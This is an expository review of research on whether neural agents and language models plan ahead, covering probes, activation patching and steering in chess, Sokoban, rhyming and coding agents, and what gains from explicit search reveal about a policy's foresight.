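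The agent trains first on trees one level deep, then on trees two levels deep. After the first stage, it solves one-level trees almost perfectly, but its success rate on a tree with *l* levels is at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1), because it has not learned to leave a node after trying all its branches. After the second stage, it also succeeds almost every time on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues' simulations, which used trees with three children per node and up to four levels, agreed with the theory. If some branches are more likely to lead to the goal and the reward shrinks with each step, the best policy tries those branches first.

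This agent discovers a dead end only by entering it, and never predicts what lies below a node. A coding agent that makes a bad edit, runs the tests and reverts the edit is searching in the same way. The proof therefore shows that a policy that outputs one action at a time can carry out a complete search with no outer program, but it does not show that the policy looks ahead. Because the proof relies on a simplified network and a training sequence designed for the task, it also does not show that outcome rewards have taught a large language model to search this way, only that they can teach such a search in that setting.

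### Learning from lookahead in a real environment

Yu and colleagues trained a model to write out lookahead in two games. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge them, and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training data came from a program that ran Monte Carlo tree search in the real game and gave a language model the resulting futures, including bad ones. The language model compared them and chose a move, or went back if the position looked poor. A model then condensed each comparison into a short explanation of what the possible moves would lead to and why the rejected ones were worse. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 25,000 of these examples from 2048 and 8,000 from Sokoban. During play, the trained model is given only the current position and has to produce the lookahead itself.

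Reinforcement learning followed, with a critic that needs no neural network. To estimate the value of a position, the program plays *M* games from it with random moves and averages the discounted rewards:

V(s_t) = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_k γ^k r_i,t+k

Here r_i,t+k is the reward in random game *i*, *k* steps after the position. Random play underestimates what a good player could achieve, but the program can finish more than 1,000 random games of 2048 in under three seconds, about the time the language model needs for one move.

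The table gives the average score in 2048 and the average number of boxes on targets in Sokoban. The variants use a smaller board for 2048 and different movement commands for Sokoban, and the model did not train on either.

| Model | 2048 | 2048, smaller board | Sokoban | Sokoban, new commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 721 | 187 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| After training on lookahead | 3,335 | 429 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
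| After reinforcement learning | 4,504 | 464 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 4,040 | 1,184 | 1.89 | 1.83 |

Training on lookahead brought most of the improvement in 2048. The small model ended slightly ahead of GPT-5 on the standard board but far behind it on the smaller one, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the board it trained on. In Sokoban it placed about half as many boxes as GPT-5. Even the 0.94 overstates its ability, because the reinforcement learning used the same levels as the test. The paper's claim that the model rivals the best closed models therefore holds only for some versions of 2048.

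The critic also helps less consistently than the main scores suggest. On the smaller 2048 board, an ordinary reinforcement learning method without it scored 487, while the two methods that used it scored 464 and 465.

In an example from the game 2048, the untrained model misjudged how tiles move and chose a poor action, while the trained model correctly described the results of several moves and picked the best. Its written predictions had improved, but its higher scores could instead come from imitation. The training examples also contained the moves chosen with the help of tree search, and a model could learn to copy those moves without using its written predictions. Yu and colleagues don't report training a control model on the same moves without the explanations, or deleting the lookahead from the trained model's text to see whether its move changes.

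## Do hidden states carry plans for later steps?

A model can also prepare for a later step without writing about it, using the hidden states that each layer computes at every token. For example, while an agent is still reading the file that contains `kernS`, its hidden states might already encode the choice to set `hit` to False.

### Reading a hidden state with a probe

Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input and guesses one fact, such as whether the code is correct. They collect many hidden states for which they know the answer and train the probe on them, leaving the model itself unchanged. A common choice is logistic regression:

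P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The term w·h is the sum of each number in the hidden state times its weight. Researchers keep probes this simple because a large classifier could compute the answer itself, so its success would reveal little about the model.

A common measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a probe might give three correct programs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect programs scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The correct program scores higher in five of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

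A high AUC shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it or plan with it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, yet counting in twos requires no planning. The same doubt applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), in which hidden states predicted a model's upcoming outputs in a random generation task. The predictions were much worse for outputs further ahead, which fits short-term planning. But they improved as more of the model's own output accumulated in the context, perhaps only because the output became more regular.

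### From a decodable fact to a plan

Suppose a probe reads the agent's hidden state while the agent is still looking at `kernS`, and correctly predicts that the agent will fix the bug. The probe may only have detected that the bug is easy. The evidence for a plan would be stronger if the probe could predict which attempts at the same bug will succeed, since the bug's difficulty is the same for all of them. It would be much stronger if researchers could alter the hidden state so that it represented the empty-string edit, and the agent then made that edit.

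Under Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition, a model plans for a word only if its internal representation of that word causes it both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). The equivalent in a coding agent would be a representation of the final edit that causes the agent to make that edit and also determines which files it opens first.

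### Probing coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They ran each model in mini-swe-agent up to ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified and every public task in SWE-Bench Pro. This produced 22,714 trajectories with a median length of 52 steps. They saved the hidden states at every fifth generated token.

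After each edit, they checked the code for four properties:

- **Well-formedness:** the code parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** the code passes the benchmark's tests.
- **Partial correctness:** fewer tests fail than at the start.
- **Regression:** at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

Each hidden state between two edits is labeled with the result of the earlier edit. The table gives the AUC for the current code at the best layer in each case.

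| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

No task appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing which tasks the agent usually solves. Probes for full correctness also reached AUCs of about 0.65 to 0.78 on the benchmark they were not trained on. When Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, the AUC fell to about 0.50.

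They then trained separate probes to predict the label *k* steps later, for *k* up to 50. The next table gives approximate AUCs for full correctness with Laguna. The values for the current code differ from those above because this test used different data.

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead such predictions work, and estimate it at roughly 25 steps. They compare it to the lookahead that other researchers have found in game-playing networks. However, at 25 steps on Verified, the probe ranks a pair of cases correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

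### What else the probes could be reading

The probes for current correctness may partly be detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, the code fails the benchmark's tests, so it can't be correct, and by definition it can't be partially correct or contain a regression either. Suppose half of the hidden states come from before the first edit, and the code is correct in 60% of the others. A probe that detected only whether an edit had happened would then have an AUC of 0.86, higher than any value in the first table. The real proportions are probably different, but the example shows that this signal alone could produce a high AUC.

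Predictions about the future have a similar weakness because the agents edit so rarely. The median trajectory has two edits, and 38% of trajectories have one or none. If two edits fell at random in a run of 52 steps, about 82% of five-step intervals and 27% of 25-step intervals would contain no edit, so the future label would be the same as the present one. Even when the agent edits the code, the label often stays the same. A probe that only detects the current state of the code could therefore appear to predict the label several steps ahead, and its AUC would fall as the interval grew, as it does here.

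Task difficulty could explain why the AUC then levels off instead of dropping to 0.5. An easy task is more likely to have correct code at any later step, so information about difficulty predicts correctness almost as well 50 steps ahead as 25. If difficulty accounts for the 0.60 at 50 steps on Pro, it probably accounts for most of the 0.65 at 25 steps too.

The choice of data makes this more likely. To use the same hidden states at every distance, Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of each run, which could be at most 100 steps long. A run of 60 steps therefore contributed only its first ten, when an agent is usually still reading code and knows little beyond the task. A second analysis looked at most 15 steps ahead and kept nearly all the runs. The AUC fell with distance there too, but this analysis can't show how far beyond 15 steps the predictions still work.

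The results for well-formedness also suggest that the probes can detect properties of the task instead of the program. On Pro, the probe for Laguna reached 0.76 using only the first layer, where the network has done very little computation, and 0.78 at the best layer. A probe trained on Pro scored barely above chance on Verified. Pro covers several programming languages and Verified only Python, so the probe may have learned which languages or projects tend to have compilation errors.

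Shuffling the labels does not rule out any of these explanations, because it breaks every link between hidden states and labels, including those that run through task difficulty or the number of edits so far. The test shows that the probe has found a real pattern, but not which explanation accounts for it.

### A control for difficulty and unchanged code

A better test would use only moments when the code is still incorrect and have the probe predict whether it will be correct 25 steps later. Copying the present label would not help, because it is the same in every case.

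The probe should also have to beat a baseline that uses only the text of the task. That text can be quite informative: according to Silva and colleagues, Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) used hidden states at the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Silva and colleagues could make the comparison with their existing data, which include up to ten attempts at each task. Suppose that in four of ten attempts at the `kernS` bug, incorrect code becomes correct within the next 25 steps. A baseline that uses only the bug report gives all ten attempts the same score, so its AUC within that task is 0.5. If a probe reached 0.65 on the same attempts, it would be detecting something specific to the individual runs.

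Another baseline should use everything the agent has written and seen so far. If the model has just written that it will set `hit` to False, a probe may only be detecting that written plan. The early judging method of Yao and colleagues used only the visible record and predicted fairly well which runs would succeed after 20 steps. Information in the hidden states would be more interesting if this baseline could not recover it from the visible record.

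Silva and colleagues warn that their probes show what information the hidden states represent, but not whether the agent uses it. To show that it does, they write, researchers would have to change the hidden state in the direction the probe learned and measure the effect on the next edit. They leave this to future work.

### Changing a future move in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the researchers removed the search, leaving a network that processes the board once and outputs a move. The network has a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where it might store a future move.

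In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a mistake unless the player foresees the rook move. The team used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker version does not, since these are the most likely to require lookahead.

The main technique was activation patching, which copies part of the hidden state from one run of the network into another. Jenner and colleagues changed each board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on both boards, and copied the hidden state of a single square from the altered board to the original. If Leela had stored the rook move at h4, replacing that square's hidden state should disrupt its choice of the knight move, even though neither piece is on h4 yet.

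Replacing the hidden state of the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Removing this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 other connections in the same component. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

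These experiments show that a future move affects the present one, which is much stronger evidence than a probe alone. They do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the team selected puzzles that favour looking ahead. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

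A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on other puzzles and argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its lookahead. A poor move therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to find a better one.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is a useful test of planning because a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Two teams studied a small network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in simulator or search program. The network updates its memory three times before each move.

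Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's hidden states than on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, although the board had not changed. This is evidence that the network keeps working on a plan rather than only recognising patterns on the board.

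Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the hidden states of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the long route's direction at the start of that route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random patterns of the same size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the intervention worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

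In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of network on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. This probe predicts which way each box will go, unlike the probes of Silva and colleagues, which predict only whether the code will be correct. The difficulty of the level therefore can't explain its success.

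They also changed what a probe would read and measured how often the agent's behavior changed to match. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changes that had the intended effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 |
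| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probe for the next box had a fairly good F1 score of 74, but changing what it read almost never changed which box the agent moved. A probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe reads. However, a weak effect can also mean that the change was too small. Bush and colleagues steered the agent's own path in more than 90% of cases, but they used simple levels and changed many squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, and they suspect that the other squares still held the old plan. The figure of 49.3% for boxes also includes attempts to push a box into a position where the level could no longer be solved, which the agent tended to resist. The figure rose to 82.5% when a change counted as successful if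 it worked for any direction that avoided such an obvious trap.

Both teams conclude that the network has a plan that guides its actions, but the evidence that it searches is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network drops a blocked route and adopts another, and they compare its method to a search that starts from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several plans at once and compares their values, though they report low confidence in this result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels each represent pushing a box in one direction, and its learned weights extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles receive negative values. The network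 can thus improve a plan step by step without listing and scoring alternatives as a tree search does.

### Planning a rhyme

Most experiments on hidden plans in language models use rhyme, because a poet who wants a good second line has to think of its last word early. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Hanna and Ameisen describe the experiment, the researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote it. When they changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it. This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it comes from one closed model.

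The evidence from open models is more mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering hidden states can change the later rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. But a model doesn't need to choose its rhyme early to rhyme well. It can write most of the second line freely and look back at the last word of the first line when it needs a rhyme. Changing the hidden state at that last word would then change the rhyme even if the model never planned ahead.

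In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities by changing the hidden state at the line break, after the first line's rhyme word and before the second line. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well, although that word was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, probes could not make useful predictions eight tokens ahead.

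Ma and Rui then ran each model on two first lines, such as lines ending in "fright" and "fear", and copied the hidden state at the line break from the second run into the first. If the model had stored its plan there, the next line should rhyme with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model in the test, this worked in 63% of completions at the best layer. In the other 13 models it almost never worked, even when they replaced the hidden states of every layer at the line break. Doing the same at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in about 75% to 85% of completions in the largest model of each family.

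So most of these models hold information about the coming rhyme at the line break but don't rely on it. Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B is the exception, because Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact figure for Gemma is uncertain (95% interval: 48% to 78%), but the difference from the other models is too large to be chance. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. They measured only the final rhyme, not whether the words before it also changed to fit.

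### Does the model prepare for the word it has chosen?

Hanna and Ameisen tested forward and backward planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which are extra networks that break part of a model's computation into features, each ideally standing for one concept.

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model must consider the noun before it writes the article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model regularly chose "an" where it was needed, while the smallest models always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. When they made those features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely. The effects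 on "a" were close to zero, probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. These results show backward planning, but only one word ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets by weakening the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they rhymed correctly roughly 60% of the time without this steering. To see whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed its last word and had the model complete it again, still steering towards the new sound. They did the same with the original second line. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line had not made that rhyme more likely. Qwen-3 therefore planned forward but showed little backward planning. In a small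 number of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, in the situations where planning helps most in training. In ordinary pretraining, a model always continues from text that someone else wrote, so a badly chosen "a" doesn't affect what it has to predict next. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because an early mistake then lowers the final reward. Coding agents often receive this kind of training, so they may plan more than these rhyming experiments suggest.

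In the literature that Silva and colleagues review, the closest causal evidence for code comes from Tahimic and Cheng (2025), who identified a direction in a model's hidden states that is necessary for generating correct code. They did not study an agent editing a codebase over many steps, and this direction does not necessarily represent a later edit.

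## Does a small gain from search show that an agent already plans?

A short argument leads from small gains to internal planning:

1. Explicit search helps an agent by adding foresight that its policy lacks.
2. Explicit search adds little to strong coding agents.
3. Their policies therefore already have most of the foresight that search could add.

The first premise is the usual reason for building a search program. Antoniades and colleagues, for example, built SWE-Search because they thought ordinary agents could not backtrack or explore alternatives. If search supplies those abilities and a strong agent gains nothing from it, the agent presumably has them already.

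The argument that a small gain from search shows an agent already plans is most convincing when the search is good. The candidates should differ, the evaluator should identify the better ones, and the benchmark should contain tasks that the agent could solve but doesn't. The same search should also clearly help a weaker model. Poor search is then unlikely to explain a small gain for the stronger model.

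Brilliantov and colleagues come closest to defending the argument. They conclude that a model capable of long autonomous work "already does much of what these techniques were designed to supply from outside". Their results partly fit the pattern just described, since only their weakest model did better inside a tree search. But they claim only that the agent does its own search, which doesn't require it to predict any results.

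Another of their experiments shows why a small gain from search is ambiguous. When they let their single-session agent, Malena, hand work to subagents, its medal rate on 14 tasks went from 55.7% to 45.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. This result doesn't show that the model already had a team of subagents inside it, because an addition can fail either because the agent doesn't need it or because it doesn't work well.

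### Two studies that point the other way

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is a greedy policy, one that takes whichever action has the best immediate score, and not a form of planning. They tested this with questions that require a path through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

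Wang and colleagues built "myopic traps", first steps that score well immediately but lead to a poor part of the graph. Greedy selection often chose them, as did beam search, which keeps several partial paths but ranks them by the same immediate scores. A program that simulated later steps before choosing took the traps much less often. All the methods performed about equally well when forced to start with the correct step, and all failed when forced into the trap. The first decision therefore accounts for most of the difference between them.

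This is good evidence that lookahead can help when immediate scores are misleading. It is weaker evidence about what language models do, because the study assumes a greedy policy. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, there is an environment in which following the rule earns no reward and the best policy earns an arbitrarily large one. But they choose the environment to make the score wrong. If the score equaled Q(s,a), the expected final reward, picking the highest-scoring action would give the best action without any search. The dispute is over whether a model's preferences contain that kind of information.

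*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) provides a more direct counterexample. It tested four models on planning problems that take 2 to 30 actions. The most expensive prompting strategies and agent architectures cost up to 20 to 30 times more without improving average success. Yet the models ignored the preconditions of actions (the facts that must hold before an action is possible) and failed to reach the goal in most cases. Some of these strategies may not count as explicit search, but it would still have been wrong to infer from the lack of improvement that the agents already planned well.

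### A case with two actions

A toy case shows how many different situations produce a gain of zero. Suppose an agent can take action A, which leads to success 60% of the time, or action B, which leads to success 40% of the time. The policy proposes A with probability *p*. An outer program asks for two proposals, and when they differ, the evaluator picks A with probability *c*. The gain over taking a single proposal is

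gain = Δ × p(1 − p) × (2c − 1)

Δ is the difference between the two success rates, 0.2. The middle factor is largest when the policy is equally likely to propose either action, and zero when it always proposes the same one. The last factor is zero when the evaluator does no better than chance. The table gives success rates and gains in percent. In the row with equally good actions, both succeed half the time.

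| Situation | p | c | Δ | One proposal | Search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy always proposes A | 1 | any | 0.2 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Policy and evaluator both guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Actions equally good | any | any | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Policy always proposes B | 0 | any | 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Policy guesses, evaluator is perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

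Search adds nothing in the first four rows, but only the policy that always proposes A could have reached its result by planning. The policy that always proposes B performs as badly as possible, and search can't improve it because the policy never gives the evaluator an alternative to score.

In the toy case, the success rates help distinguish these situations. On a real benchmark, nobody knows how well the best available action would have done. An agent that scores 60% may always be choosing the best action available, or it may be missing actions that would have succeeded more often.

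The last row shows that the gain can be small even when the policy has no foresight and the evaluator is perfect. Two proposals add only five points here because they are the same half the time. Five proposals would add about nine.

Coding agents are often close to one of the conditions under which search adds nothing. Most of the evaluators compared earlier achieved only a fifth to two fifths of the possible gain from choosing among finished runs. SWE-Search's agent tended to repeat nearly the same action unless it received feedback on its earlier attempt. Agents may also leave available help unused. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents are reluctant to call a world model as a tool, even when doing so would improve their foresight. If an agent rarely requests predictions, its small gain results from that reluctance and is weak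 evidence of how well it can predict on its own.

### When a wrong choice costs little

The toy case assumes that the agent can't undo its first choice. Suppose instead that it can see when an action has failed, undo it and try the other one, and that the two results are independent. Its probability of success is then 76% whether it starts with A (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) or B (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). An outer program that always picks A first therefore saves some time but doesn't raise the success rate.

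Many bug fixes are like this, so a reactive agent could match a planner on them if its tests expose the mistake and it has enough steps left to fix it.

Trial and error is also consistent with the largest effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured. They ran the same model in two ways for up to six hours. In one, as in older search programs, the model worked from a description of the data and could not run its own code. In the other, it was a coding agent with direct access to the machine. For GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, this access improved performance dramatically, and by more than any search strategy or other addition did.

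This finding suggests that much of the agent's strength comes from feedback, because an agent that could foresee the results of its experiments would have less need to run them. But even an excellent planner needs facts about the data that a short description leaves out, and it could learn them in a few minutes of exploration. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of exploring the data from the benefit of running experiments.

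A benchmark can also make the gain from search look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the tasks have tests that no correct patch passes, and the plain loop already solves 75% of all tasks, search can add at most five points. The remaining 5% are probably the hardest solvable tasks, so the measured gain would be even smaller.

### Foresight that has become a habit

A chess player who has studied openings can make a move that prepares an attack ten moves later without calculating anything. The foresight came earlier, when someone analysed the opening. A model's training could have a similar effect. If the model succeeds more often in runs where it reproduces the bug first, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to do so, whether or not it ever predicts what would happen otherwise.

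Experiments on MuZero show how much of the benefit of search can end up in a policy this way. MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns a model of its environment and runs Monte Carlo tree search with it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off the search in different parts of the process and tested the program on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated robots. In the table, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

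| Where the program used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the final evaluation | 100 |

Search during training nearly doubled the score, from 46.7 to 90.3, and search in the final evaluation added less than ten points more. Lookahead matters in these tasks despite the small gain at evaluation, since the policy owed much of its strength to search during training. The trained policy may also look ahead by itself, but the scores can't confirm this, because a policy that had simply learned to reproduce the search's choices would score the same.

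The gain behind that average also varied widely between tasks. Search at evaluation was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. It made little difference in most of the others, including Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, even when they seem to. Sokoban also left little room for improvement, since the full program solved 97% of the levels.

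### The same policy with different searches

Hamrick and colleagues then kept the trained agents fixed and changed only the search. On seven of the tasks, the normal search scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the policy alone. Raising the budget to 625 simulations per move lowered scores by a median of 4.7 points compared with the normal search, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised scores by a median of only about two points.

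Breadth-first search, which examines every action without using the policy's preferences, did far worse than the policy alone, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, for example, this search could try all five moves and take the one with the highest estimated value. The agent had little experience of what followed moves that the policy rarely made, so its value estimates for them were poor, and the search kept finding bad moves with high estimates.

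*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a related weakness in the learned model, which was less accurate for policies unlike those that had collected its training data. In the game Lunar Lander and in Atari's Breakout, search with this model failed completely unless the policy guided it.

In these experiments, the gain from search changed from positive to strongly negative while the policy stayed the same. The gain therefore depends on the search method, the evaluator and the task as well as the policy, so it can't measure only the policy's foresight. Search programs for coding agents vary at least as much as the ones in these experiments.

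### How far a small gain should move an opinion

A small gain is still some evidence of planning if planning makes it more likely. Suppose that a strong search would produce a small gain with probability 0.8 if the agent plans internally, and with probability 0.5 if it doesn't, because of weak evaluators, repeated proposals and the other explanations above. These numbers are invented for illustration. If someone starts out thinking that planning is as likely as not, Bayes' rule gives

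P(planning | small gain) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

A small gain from search raises the probability that the agent already plans from 0.50 to 0.62. A large gain would lower it to 0.29, because a large gain has probability 0.2 if the agent already plans and 0.5 if it doesn't.

Three independent studies with small gains would raise the probability to about 0.80. But the existing studies are not independent in the sense used in the calculation. If several use evaluators with the same weakness, they will all find small gains for the same reason, and the later studies will add little evidence.

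A better experiment would help more than repeating the same kind of experiment. If it had a near-perfect evaluator, varied candidates and enough solvable tasks, an agent without foresight should rarely show a small gain. If the probability of a small gain from such an agent fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a single small gain would raise the probability of planning from 0.50 to 0.89, provided the experiment also ruled out habits. None of the coding studies described so far meets all of these conditions.

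### A large gain for a network that was already strong

A large gain from search does not show that a policy lacks foresight, either. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program reached 5,185. Its neural network alone, without tree search, reached 3,055 by always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability.

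Search therefore added 2,130 points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network alone was still a very strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. It ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors, and the network alone would win about 37% of games against it.

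The gap was large partly because of how the network learned. In each position, the program ran a tree search guided by the network and recorded π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. Training then adjusted the network's own move probabilities **p** towards π, and its estimate *v* of the result towards the actual winner *z*, by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the possible moves *a*, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search spends 40% of its visits on that move, training pushes the probability towards 40%. The improved network then guides a better search, which sets a harder target, so the network can keep learning from the search without matching it.

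MuZero shows the same pattern. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced it, found that throughout training, MuZero played the Atari game Ms. Pacman better with search than with the network alone.

The ratings don't show whether AlphaGo Zero's network looked ahead internally or had learned to recognize good moves without doing so. The experiments on Leela's chess network, described earlier, show that a network of this general kind can represent a later move and use it to choose the current one. Leela normally plays with a tree search as well, so explicit search can still be useful when a network looks ahead internally.

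Go also has nearly everything a search program needs. The rules provide a perfect simulator, and the network's value estimates come from millions of finished games. A player can't take back a bad move, and a strong opponent will punish it. Bug fixing offers much less of this, which could explain why search helps less there, even if coding models planned no better than a Go network.

### Planning without a search program

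Whether a policy that has learned to make good choices counts as planning depends partly on the definition. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) note that many definitions require explicit lookahead with a model of the environment. They ask what to call a network that imitates this process almost perfectly, and propose judging an agent by its behaviour instead. They say a planning agent should handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time to compute.

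The kind of recurrent network that Bush and colleagues later examined solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban levels after a billion training steps. An agent with a built-in method for imagining 15 steps ahead solved 84%.

The network also met the other criteria reasonably well. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. After training on levels with four boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

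Guez and colleagues gave their agent extra thinking time by making it do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Bush and colleagues found a similar gain, 5.3% from five such steps, in a version that updates its memory only once per move. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the repeated updates in Guez and colleagues' main design.

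This is harder to explain as a stored response, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that the network computes a future route. The later experiments that altered its plan are much better evidence of that.

Explicit search solved more of the hardest levels even in the family of agents that provides the best evidence for a plan inside a network. Guez and colleagues' best network solved 80% of these levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours. The two methods used different networks, so the 14-point difference isn't an exact measure of the gain from search.

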